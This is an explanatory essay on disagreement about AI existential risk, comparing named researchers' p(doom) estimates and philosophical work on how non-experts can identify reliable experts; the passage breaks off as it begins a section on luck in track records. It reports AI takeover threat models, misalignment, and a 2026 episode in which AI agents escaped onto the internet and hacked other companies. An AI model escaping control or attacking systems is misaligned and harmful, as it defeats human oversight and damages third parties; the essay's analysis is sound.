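# Whether a few people outside the mainstream are right about AI risk, and how to identify them

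## Who is outside the mainstream on AI risk, and what it would mean for them to be right

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or some other catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The worry is decades older than today's AI systems. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, traces one of its central ideas to the mathematician I. J. Good. He reasoned that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought such a machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

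People who follow AI risk often express their view as a single number, p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The stated numbers range from zero to 99.9% and higher. To a degree, people are estimating different things. If they weren't, some of them would have to be badly wrong. The mainstream view is the range of opinion that most researchers in a given group hold at a given date. A dissenter is someone well outside that range, in either direction.

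### Positions from near certainty to zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president. The New York Times profiled Yudkowsky in 2025 under the headline *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*. The two men's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that if anybody builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die (The Decoder, *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*). *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's argument that AI ability has no ceiling at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. It adds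 that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert the outcome.

A year after the book, the anniversary post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026; So8res is Soares's user name) recounted how OpenAI's agents had got out onto the internet that summer and hacked other companies. Soares has acted on his estimate. In an interview covered in Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*, he said he has paid nothing into his retirement account for about a decade.

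Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, bases his estimate on a different argument. He said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that controlling a superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, however advanced the AI becomes and whoever attacks it. In 2024 he argued that a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will still go wrong at some point (reported by Tangermann in *Researcher Estimates 99.9 Percent Chance AI Will Destroy Humankind*). *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions on AI risk, breaks the argument into premises: nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely; formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, approaches certainty without reaching it; a system that modifies itself can store parts of its code elsewhere; and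 an existential mistake allows no second chance.

That last premise matters most. Yampolskiy's near-certainty follows only if a single failure, at any time in a century, is enough to kill everyone. Banks and airlines depend on software with bugs in it, and a reader who expects most AI failures to also be small and recoverable can accept his other premises and still arrive at a low probability of extinction.

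According to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs after years as Meta's chief AI scientist, calls any estimate a wild guess and thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The psychologist Steven Pinker attacks the concept of intelligence behind the high estimates. He argues that intelligence is not a quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes this argument and replies that his own case needs only the everyday sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and in which some later model will be more intelligent than people. That reply addresses whether machines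 can surpass humans overall, but not how far slow experiments would hold a superhuman system back, which is the stronger half of Pinker's point. Pinker continued the exchange in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), published on 23 November, which took up the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

Others on this side object more to how the risk is framed than to the probability assigned to it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity's did, and that superintelligence is a poor guide to policy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that large language models will lead to general intelligence, yet he campaigns for strict regulation of AI. Prakash Narayanan, an investor and podcast host, puts the chance of AI doom by 2050 at zero.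 He argues in Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that the market will stop any one AI from taking control of the future, because somebody has to pay for every data centre.

The figures that made news in 2026 lie between these ends. On 8 September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, posted his estimate on X. Many people commented on it, including Harford (2026) in *The problem with P(doom)*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported it alongside the older estimate of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer, about the same odds, and his answer appears in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a figure for the coming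 twelve months, which is quoted by Wennerberg (2026) in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

| Who | Stated probability | Of what | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | 99.9% | AI wipes out humanity | 100 years (from 2024) | Tangermann |
| Yudkowsky | 99.5% | AI kills the reporter he is talking to | no limit given | The New York Times |
| Soares | over 50% | humans no longer around | 10 years | Business Today |
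| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no limit given | Axios |
| Shlegeris | maybe 20% | AI misalignment ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | 1 year | Wennerberg |
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Harford |
| Hinton | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | 10 years | International Business Times |
| LeCun | far below nuclear war | "doom", undefined | no limit given | Scribner |
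| Prakash Narayanan | zero | "doom" | 2050 | Shapira |

The third and fourth columns matter as much as the second. *List of p(doom) values*, kept by the campaign group PauseAI, warns that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Yampolskiy for his probability, Yampolskiy first asked "What's the timeframe?", and Fridman picked a hundred years (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). Suppose the danger were a constant 50% per decade, which is lower than Soares's estimate. The chance of surviving ten decades would be 0.5 to the tenth power, about 0.001, and the chance of extinction within a century would be 99.9%, which is Yampolskiy's figure. By the same arithmetic, Hubinger's 10% per decade becomes 65% per century. None of these people thinks the danger is constant, but the calculation shows how much of an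 apparent disagreement can come from different time horizons. Time limits also get changed in retelling. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that no data support such numbers, but turns Hubinger's "next decade" into a deadline of 2030.

Definitions of doom vary just as much. Prakash Narayanan puts his p(doom) at zero, but he also estimates a 5% chance that silicon will replace every human body by 2050, which plenty of people would count as doom. The thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares is about what happens *if* somebody builds superintelligence with current methods. Someone who gave that thesis a 95% chance of being right, and put the chance of anybody building it at 40%, would have a p(doom) of 38% from this source.

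### How the mainstream moved

In the early 2010s few AI researchers worked on extinction risk or spoke about it in public, but their private estimates were less dismissive. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, in a survey now available as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). On average, respondents gave an 18% chance of an existential catastrophe if machines reached human-level intelligence. The most-cited AI authors gave 8%, and people from conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 24%, so even then the "mainstream" estimate varied threefold depending on who was asked.

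Public opinion in the field shifted in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. Hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, signed a one-sentence statement that put extinction risk from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. In a large survey that year, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment within a century at about 5%. By September 2026, Amodei was publicly asking for a slower pace in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. More than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories had by then signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*.

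Views on timing changed again in November. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an AI that can match a laboratory's own researchers in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, formerly of the US AI Safety Institute, went further, describing a potential takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months and calling for a pause. Mowshowitz, whose own p(doom) is around 70%, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely and worries that some people are overreacting.

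Who counts as a dissenter on AI risk depends on the group and the year, so calling someone a lone voice means little unless the writer names both. Among laboratory leaders and surveyed researchers, 10% is now an ordinary estimate of the risk, and the outliers are Soares and Yampolskiy above and LeCun and Prakash Narayanan below. Outside those groups, different views are unusual. When Alex Wennerberg, a blogger, asked at a talk by a left-wing technology critic why activists against data centres and activists against extinction had so little to do with each other, the audience laughed. Narayanan claims that at least four billion people do not believe in doom by 2050, which would make everyone else in the table the dissenters. He offers no survey for this, and never having considered the question is different from putting the risk at zero.

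### Five claims inside "right about AI risk"

A person who turns out to be right about AI risk may have been right that the risk exists, or about its size, its timing, its mechanism, or how to reduce it.

The claim that the risk exists has the widest support, and the 2023 statement commits its signatories to little more than that and to treating the risk as a priority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, goes further, claiming "a broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. The best figure it offers is that 38% of surveyed researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which means that 62% gave a lower chance.

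The size of the risk depends on which harms are counted. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a harm catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and recovery remains possible, and existential if recovery is impossible. One person can sensibly assign very different probabilities to the two. In 2023, Christiano gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but about a 20% chance of extinction.

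People who expect powerful AI sooner also don't always think the risk is larger. MIRI's researchers would not rule out superhuman AI within a year or two, and would be only "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. An uneventful 2027 would therefore be evidence against Christiano's latest warning, but hardly any against theirs. Prakash Narayanan expects AI to begin improving itself within a year, which is sooner than many people who fear AI expect, but sees no danger of doom in that.

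Grey and Segerie divide AI risk by mechanism into misuse (people employ AI to do harm), misalignment (the system pursues goals its makers did not intend) and systemic risk (no single system misbehaves, but people gradually lose control of their institutions). Yudkowsky's case rests on misalignment. If a terrorist group used an obedient model to design a pandemic, his risk estimate would look prescient even though his explanation of the cause was wrong.

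Even people who otherwise agree about AI risk disagree about remedies. Yampolskiy says that a pause is not enough and wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, while Amodei wants a slower pace but continues to build AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that he had not said what anybody should do about it. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about the danger. Conversely, Marcus could be right that present systems need strict rules and also right that those systems will never become superintelligent.

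### What one outcome can show

A single outcome can't show whether a 10% forecast was right. If the event doesn't happen, forecasts of 1% and 30% would look fine too, and if it does, 10% may still have been the best estimate anyone could make beforehand. Only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% can be proven wrong by a single outcome, so Prakash Narayanan's position is among the most testable.

Survival so far is weak evidence for the same reason. Compare Shlegeris's 20% for the coming year with a sceptic's zero. The sceptic gives a normal year a probability of 1 and Shlegeris gives it 0.8, so a normal year would move the odds towards the sceptic by a factor of 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. If the danger begins only when somebody builds superintelligence, both sides predict survival until then, and the quiet years are not evidence for either. They do count against people who said that the catastrophe would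 have come by now. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed a better test, which is that people focused on doom should pause and seriously reconsider if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in 2025. Valentine doesn't define "basically", and after the summer of 2026 the condition looks harder to meet.

Forecasting researchers avoid having to judge a forecaster on a single case by collecting many cases. A forecaster has good *calibration* if, for example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance happen. The *Brier score* measures accuracy as the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 90%, 60% and 20% to three events and only the first occurs. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, which average to about 0.14. Saying 50% every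 time would have scored 0.25. Saying 100%, 100% and 0% would have scored 0.33, because squaring makes confident mistakes count heavily.

This method doesn't work for extinction, because forecasts can be scored only if someone survives. If ten years pass safely, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, one of 10% scores 0.01, and one of 0.01% scores almost zero, and lower scores are better. Extinction would reverse the ranking, but nobody would be left to calculate it. The lowest forecast therefore gets the best score whenever anyone is alive to do the scoring, whether or not it was the best estimate. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring experts' predictions, is now part of a project that also asks about smaller AI disasters, starting from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. People would survive those disasters to score the forecasts, and Harford suggests we may learn something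 from them about the larger risks. The project's forecasters, which are themselves AI systems, put the chance of AI killing about a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. A good record on small disasters would support those figures only if large ones arise in the same way, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

### Skill, luck and other people's opinions

Estimates of the risk range from zero to near certainty, so someone will look right whatever happens. A person is right by skill if their estimate depends on evidence that bears on the outcome, so that different evidence would have changed it. Someone who would have said 99%, or zero, whatever the evidence can only be right by luck. David Shariatmadari, reviewing the MIRI book, points out that history is full of failed predictions of catastrophe as well as ignored warnings, but that one can be "overconfident, inconsistent,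 a serial doom-monger, and still be right" (Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*). A doom-monger's prediction can come true, but that possibility gives nobody a reason to believe it beforehand.

Before judging any individual dissenter, it helps to consider the *base rate*, which is how often people who dissent from a field's main view are right. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2 in 100 dissenters are right, and that some mark of quality, such as technical depth, appears in 80% of those who are right and 20% of those who are wrong. Among 1,000 dissenters, 16 who are right and 196 who are wrong would have the mark. A dissenter with the mark would have about an 8% chance of being right, which is roughly four times the base rate, but would still probably be wrong. Nobody knows the true base rate for AI risk, and people can argue for a high or low figure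 by choosing which past warnings to count.

Most people cannot assess the arguments in full and rely in part on *deference*, which means moving their own belief towards another person's because of who holds it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains that he had worried more about climate change, but noticed that many very intelligent people disagreed with him about AI and that he had thought about it much less than they had. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety and began to study the question. Other people's opinions influenced what he chose to study. Hinton went further and changed his estimate. In 2024 he put the existential threat at more than 50% on his own view of the arguments, and at 10–20% once he took account of what others thought. The lower figure may well be the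 wiser one. But if Hinton and his colleagues move towards each other's estimates, those estimates converge without any new evidence, and ten experts who all say 10% may amount to far fewer than ten independent opinions.

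## Philosophical arguments about whether outsiders can recognise an expert

A person without expertise who wants to defer to an expert has to decide whom to believe when two experts disagree. Philosophers call this the *novice/expert problem*. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the modern version of the problem in *Experts* (2001), replying to John Hardwig's argument that a layperson's trust in an expert is always blind.

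Goldman defines an expert as someone who has far more true beliefs about a subject than most people, and the skill to find true answers to new questions in it. In his weaker sense of the word, an expert knows the evidence and what the leading researchers make of it, but may be wrong about the subject itself. Many people are experts on AI risk in the weak sense. Nobody can yet say who is an expert in the strong sense, because that depends on who is right, and prominent researchers such as Yudkowsky and LeCun contradict each other.

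Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. In his view, the evidence need only justify the novice in giving one expert somewhat more credence than the other.

### The experts' arguments

Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, which are statements within the field that a novice can't check. *Exoteric* statements are those a novice can check, now or later. Technical vocabulary makes some statements esoteric, but a novice can also understand a statement and still have no way to check whether it is true.

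The case for AI doom contains many plain-English statements, such as "A superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals", and a reader can easily mistake understanding them for being able to assess them. Yampolskiy's argument combines a claim that outsiders can check with one that they can't. Anyone who has used a computer can roughly confirm that complex software has bugs, but they can't check whether a single bug in a superintelligence would kill everyone.

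Goldman suggests that a novice who can't judge the subject can judge the debate instead. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this *dialectical superiority*, and warns that quick, smooth answers may come from coaching. In the exchange between Pinker and Alexander, for example, a reader can see without knowing about AI that Alexander largely passed over the point about slow experiments.

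Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that a well-prepared debater will always outshine a genuine expert, unless the expert also debates well. Disputes about climate change have lasted partly for this reason. On AI risk, judging expertise by debate favours whoever has practised most. Yudkowsky has been answering objections for more than twenty years, while a researcher who finds the idea far-fetched has little reason to prepare. Yudkowsky would probably win most such debates whether or not he is right, so his winning them is weak evidence. A novice would learn more from an objection that Yudkowsky had heard for years and still couldn't answer.

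### Agreement, and when it counts

Goldman objects that counting experts, though it looks easier than following their arguments, can mislead outsiders because a large group can contain very little independent judgement. If a guru's disciples believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand disciples add nothing to the guru's word. Similarly, a rumour is no more credible after a tenth person repeats it.

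He shows this with probabilities. Let H be a disputed claim, such as "superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone". Write X(H) for the fact that expert X believes it, and Y(H) for the fact that Y does. When both believe H, a novice should multiply the odds on H by

$$\frac{P(X(H)\mid H)}{P(X(H)\mid \text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(Y(H)\mid X(H)\text{ and }H)}{P(Y(H)\mid X(H)\text{ and not }H)}$$

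The fraction on the right is what Y contributes. If Y copies X on everything, its top and bottom are both 1, so Y contributes nothing. Y also contributes nothing if Y agrees with X 40% of the time whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement adds weight only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

Suppose an expert, X, has an 80% chance of believing a hypothesis, H, if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. A novice who starts at even odds and learns that X believes H should become 80% confident in it. If a second, equally reliable and independent expert also believes H, the novice's confidence should rise to 94%. If the second expert instead agrees with X 90% of the time when X is right and 60% of the time when X is wrong, their agreement should raise it only to 86%. If the second expert always agrees with X, it should stay at 80%.

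The more people endorse a claim, the more it matters whether they judged it independently. More than 1,300 laboratory employees signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. If their judgements were independent, and each signature raised the odds that the letter's claims are true by 1%, together they would multiply those odds by more than 400,000. The signatures should not move anyone that far, because the signatories are colleagues who use the same models and talk to each other every day. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume independence until there is evidence against it. Goldman answered that this is a bad default because people in one field are so often influenced by the same third person.

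Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that relying on how many experts hold each view is often a bad idea, but rejects Goldman's general principle that non-independent opinions add nothing. He argues that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours don't make the principle plausible. He ends with a qualified defence of relying on numbers. He thinks the truth behind Goldman's principle lies in what economists call *information cascades*, in which people choose one after another and can see the earlier choices. Once the first few agree, it can be rational for everyone after them to go along, even those whose own evidence supports a different choice, so the hundredth choice reveals almost nothing about what the hundredth person knew.

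Jennifer Lackey later raised a related objection, which Barnett discusses in *Belief Dependence* using the example of a logic exam. Chad copies his answer from Beth. If he copied blindly, his answer adds no evidence for anyone who has seen hers. But if he first looked over her working, or satisfied himself that she is good at logic, his agreement is some evidence. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad would catch half of her mistakes and never change a correct answer. He is then twice as likely to agree when she is right as when she is wrong, so his agreement raises the probability that their answer is correct from 83% to 91%. Goldman's formula gives the same result, and he explicitly allows for a follower who weighs the leader's reasons. The remaining dispute over this version of the objection is mostly about how many followers do so.

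*Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, by Alves and Posselt, illustrates Lackey's view with two specialists who accept a claim after reading the same new book. The second specialist's agreement still adds some evidence, because each applied their own expertise when reading it. If a virologist and a computer-security researcher both found the MIRI book convincing, that would be better evidence than if only one had.

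Barnett proposes a different test, on which an opinion is dependent if you could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions you already had. This test also covers people who have never met. Suppose that millions of people tell the sex of chickens by how they strut, and one woman does it by their head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions call a chicken male and the woman calls it female, it is equally likely to be male or female, because the millions all use the same method and so their opinions count as one.

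A novice who discounts high estimates of AI risk because the people who hold them think alike has to discount the lower estimates of machine-learning researchers for the same reason. Many of the people with high estimates read the same forums, above all LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded. They learned the argument from the same few writers, and some of them live on grants from the same funders. Someone who thought the danger negligible would have little reason to join this community, so its agreement was largely predictable. But a machine-learning researcher who thought the field's work would probably kill everyone would have a strong reason to leave or never enter, so the lower estimates of those who stay were predictable too. These researchers also share employers, conferences and a financial interest in continued development, and many of them judge future systems by the ones they work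 with now.

Opinions that run against a person's background should count for more. Hinton spent his career on neural networks, so his warning was harder to predict than one from a MIRI researcher. A long-standing LessWrong member who concluded that the risk was tiny would deserve the same extra attention. A novice tallying opinions should also use Hinton's own, higher estimate of the risk instead of his 10–20%, which already allows for what other people think. Using the lower figure would count those people twice. Barnett imagines a student who polls three friends and adopts the majority answer. She may well be more reliable than any of them, but her answer adds nothing for someone who has already asked all three.

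Open argument makes a shared background less of a problem. *Value of independence between experts* describes "critical triangulation", in which groups that draw on a wider set of critical viewpoints are less likely to wrongly accept a hypothesis. LessWrong members do criticise each other's reasoning, so their agreement is better evidence than agreement among disciples. But a large group of programmers can argue freely and still miss an objection that a virologist would quickly raise.

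### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman sees credentials as a form of agreement. A university awards a doctorate to people who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that its examiners consider fundamental. Someone who rejects those fundamentals will struggle to earn one, whether or not they are right, so credentials tend to count against dissenters.

Credentials do little to help an outsider choose between the most eminent people on AI risk. Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and they disagree sharply about the danger. Yudkowsky has no university degree, which is a reason to doubt him on how to train a neural network but a weaker reason to doubt him on what superintelligence would do, since no university examines anyone on that. Levy points out that a novice who asks "meta-experts" to rate the candidates faces the same problem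 in choosing the meta-experts.

A novice can more easily find out about experts' interests. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Nearly everyone in the AI dispute has something to gain. Amodei sells the technology he warns about, Prakash Narayanan invests, LeCun is building a new company, and MIRI depends on donations from people who fear AI. A layperson can list these interests but can't easily tell which distorts judgement most. Levy makes the same complaint about climate science, where each side accuses the other of being motivated by money.

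The oncology figures suggest a better use of this evidence, which is to give more weight to claims that go against the speaker's interests. If company-sponsored studies rarely reach unfavourable conclusions, one that does deserves particular notice. Similarly, a warning from someone who gave up a job at an AI company to make it counts for more than the same warning from a charity whose income depends on the danger. Reassurance from a safety researcher whose grant depends on there being a problem would also count for more. Soares's decision not to save for retirement is evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is right.

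Bias can also affect a whole field, and Goldman regards this as the harder case because the novice has no unbiased members to compare with the rest. A research community may overstate the strength of its evidence to attract funds, or leave out people who would have noticed something the others missed. That could apply to AI safety researchers competing for grants and to AI developers competing for investors.

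Goldman considers track records the most promising way for a novice to identify an expert. He observes that a claim only specialists can assess now may later become one that anyone can check. In 2001, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anybody in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. A novice who sees someone repeatedly get such answers right can infer that the person knows something, without understanding how they do it. Luck is a poor explanation when there are many possible answers, as there are to the question of how to land a spacecraft on the Moon.

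Outsiders can check a forecast that an AI model will be able to do a certain task by a certain year, just as they can check a predicted eclipse. They can't check a p(doom) this way, because nobody would be left to do so after an extinction. Even survivable outcomes can stay in dispute. Levy notes that researchers still disagree about whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered mortality, though deaths are among the easiest things to count. He adds that when outsiders can easily read a record, the dispute tends not to last, so lasting disputes are mostly ones in which track records have already failed to help.

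### Cognitive islands

Some fields may give outsiders no usable record. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* calls a field a *cognitive island* if only an expert in it can tell who the other experts are. Such a field has no test of expertise whose result a non-expert can read, and no link to another field that has such a test.

Aeronautical engineering is not an island, because outsiders can see that planes rarely fall out of the sky. A passenger who understands nothing about wings can trust the profession and therefore its licences. Particle physics offers most people no such test, but nuclear engineers rely on particle physicists, and anyone can see that reactors and bombs work. Nguyen calls the use of such links *indirect calibration*, a term he takes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. He thinks the likeliest islands are moral and aesthetic judgement. He also describes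 near-islands, or "cognitive swamps", where tests exist but are obscure, such as high finance before the mortgage crash.

AI risk is too mixed a subject to be an island as a whole. The table applies Nguyen's two conditions to the separate claims.

| Claim | Test that an outsider can read | Link to a field with such a test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A present AI system can write working software | Yes: the program runs or it doesn't | Not needed | Not an island |
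| AI will be able to do a named task by a named date | Yes, once the date arrives | Not needed | Not an island |
| Present systems sometimes pursue goals their makers did not intend | In part: the behaviour is visible, its cause is open to dispute | Yes, through commercial AI products | Swamp |
| A system far more capable than people would pursue its own goals and defeat us | None before somebody builds one | Weak | Island, or close to one |
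| Even a 1% chance of extinction justifies halting development | None | None | Island (a moral claim) |

The link in the third row is real. Safety researchers, including Christiano, did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models using people's ratings of the models' answers. Chatbot companies came to depend on this method. A novice who sees that chatbots mostly do what users ask therefore has some reason to trust those researchers about present models.

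That trust doesn't automatically carry over to the fourth row. A reactor would fail if the physicists were badly wrong, but today's chatbots would work equally well whether Yudkowsky or LeCun were right about superintelligence. Outsiders' ability to judge the claim depends on whether weaker systems fail in the same way as stronger ones. If they do, and capabilities grow step by step, outsiders will get a test they can understand at each step, and the claim will gradually become less isolated from evidence they can check. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive failure to be different in kind from earlier ones. A novice would need the expertise in question to judge whether they are right.

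When OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in the summer of 2026, anybody could read about it. One person can take the episode as an early case of what MIRI predicted, and another as a familiar sort of security failure. But deciding between these readings takes expertise, so the claim belongs in a swamp at best.

Nguyen's main worry about islands is what he calls a *runaway echo chamber*. It can arise when a person uses their own beliefs to choose experts, relies on those experts to check the same beliefs, and has no independent way to detect mistakes. This can happen even to someone who consults experts conscientiously and in good faith. A reader who finds MIRI's argument compelling will tend to regard the people who accept it as clear thinkers, and will follow their recommendations to others who accept it. A reader who finds the argument absurd will do the same with Pinker and LeCun. Both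 readers will become more confident in their original views.

Nguyen thinks expert advice can still be useful on a cognitive island. Someone with partial knowledge can recognise a greater expert, for instance by seeing that an adviser's arguments are repeatedly better than their own. But they have to use their own judgement to do this, so it helps people who start out roughly right and can lead others further astray. Listening to everyone equally doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Nguyen cites computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which this improved people's beliefs only if confident speakers were more often correct. On AI risk, some people are highly confident that the danger is very high, and others that it is very low.

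Islands also make it impossible to agree on a public licence, a method of certifying experts that all sides accept. A government could appoint a panel to rule on how dangerous superintelligence would be, but Yudkowsky and LeCun would choose different members, and neither would have to accept the other's panel.

### Whose expertise is relevant

Choosing a panel means deciding which profession should fill it. During the COVID pandemic, Levy recalls, people argued over whether epidemiologists, economists or political scientists were best placed to advise on lockdowns. Following Nathan Ballantyne, philosophers use the term *epistemic trespassing* for passing judgement as an expert on a question outside one's own field. But it is hard to know where a field ends. One philosopher cited the physicist William Happer, who denies that people are causing climate change, as a trespasser. Levy answers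 that climate science draws heavily on physics, so being a physicist doesn't settle whether Happer is trespassing.

The borders of AI risk are even less clear. Machine-learning researchers, forecasters and economists all have relevant expertise on whether and when anybody will build superintelligence. Alignment researchers study what goals it would have. Whether it could overcome human defences is partly a question of computer security and biology, and whether people would stop it in time is a question of politics. Philosophers can check whether the conclusions follow from the premises and whether a word like "intelligence" changes meaning halfway through an argument.

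A probability of doom depends on all of this, and nobody is an expert in all of it. Suppose doom requires four things to happen in turn, and an engineer knows for certain that the first will. If each of the other three could have a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, given the steps before it, the engineer's probability of doom could still be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%.

Skill in building AI may not imply skill in judging its risk. In Levy's example of car repair, working brake pads are evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but much weaker evidence that you needed new ones. Similarly, a working chatbot shows outsiders that its makers can build chatbots, but little about whether they can judge the danger of its successors.

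People who build AI systems know better than others where those systems break down, so LeCun's doubts about what large language models can become deserve weight. But skill in building doesn't seem enough to settle the size of the risk, since Hinton and LeCun both have it and disagree widely. Alignment researchers work more closely on the subject, but many chose it because they already thought the danger serious, and they too have only studied systems weaker than the ones that worry them. Forecasters are practised at turning mixed evidence into a probability, but mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. Each group has expertise in part of the problem, so any member who gives a figure for the whole risk, whether a dissenter or in the mainstream, is partly judging matters outside their expertise.

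### Levy's case for giving up

Levy concludes that philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice/expert problem. He argues that each of Goldman's tests requires expertise that the novice lacks. For example, to judge whether a consensus is independent enough, you need to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on each other, and this differs even between neighbouring subfields. If experts are unreliable when they judge disputes outside their own field, novices will be at least as unreliable. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, also argues that the public is not equipped to judge disagreements between experts.

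Levy accepts that people use Goldman's criteria and that this filters out some bad sources, but he thinks they are extending trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor employed by one. By the same procedure, someone who trusts a climate-sceptic television channel will trust the guests it introduces as experts. The sceptic ends up with false beliefs because they started by trusting a bad source, and applying the criteria more carefully wouldn't help.

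A layperson who followed Levy would therefore keep trusting reliable institutions and accept what they endorse, instead of trying to decide whether Yudkowsky or LeCun is right. Levy admits that "trust well" may not be very useful advice, though he thinks it is correct. On AI risk, someone who trusts surveys of researchers, a Nobel laureate and the head of a leading laboratory will get estimates of roughly 5%, 10% and 25%. They could rule out zero and 99.9% for now, but they would have done so even if one of those extremes were correct, so Levy's method can't identify a dissenter who is right. He would allow an exception where a field shows clear signs of corruption, such as a bad field-wide track record.

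His objections are strongest against anyone who wants Goldman's tests to settle a dispute, which is more than Goldman asked of them. Suppose a layperson puts the risk at 10% and then hears a warning from an engineer who has resigned over it. If the layperson thinks such a warning is one and a half times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, the estimate should rise to about 14%. The layperson may have misjudged that ratio, but ignoring the warning would also be a judgement, because it would treat the warning as equally likely in both cases.

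Levy would focus on changing the conditions in which people decide whom to trust. When trade grew beyond people who knew each other, buyers and sellers could no longer rely on personal reputation and came to depend on trade associations, stock exchanges and government regulation. He wants equivalents for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people, real experts are easier to find than charlatans, and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. He gives no example for AI, but one could be a public register where researchers, executives and critics record dated predictions about AI capabilities and accidents, and an independent body scores them.

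## What calculations and simulations show about luck in track records

A public register of scored predictions would help a novice only if people rarely got good scores by luck. That depends on how many people make predictions, how many questions they answer, and how much better the experts are than everyone else.

### A perfect score among a thousand people

Suppose 1,000 people each answer ten yes/no questions about the future. Of these, 990 guess, with a 50% chance of being right each time, and 10 are experts who are right 80% of the time. Assume for now that the questions are unrelated.

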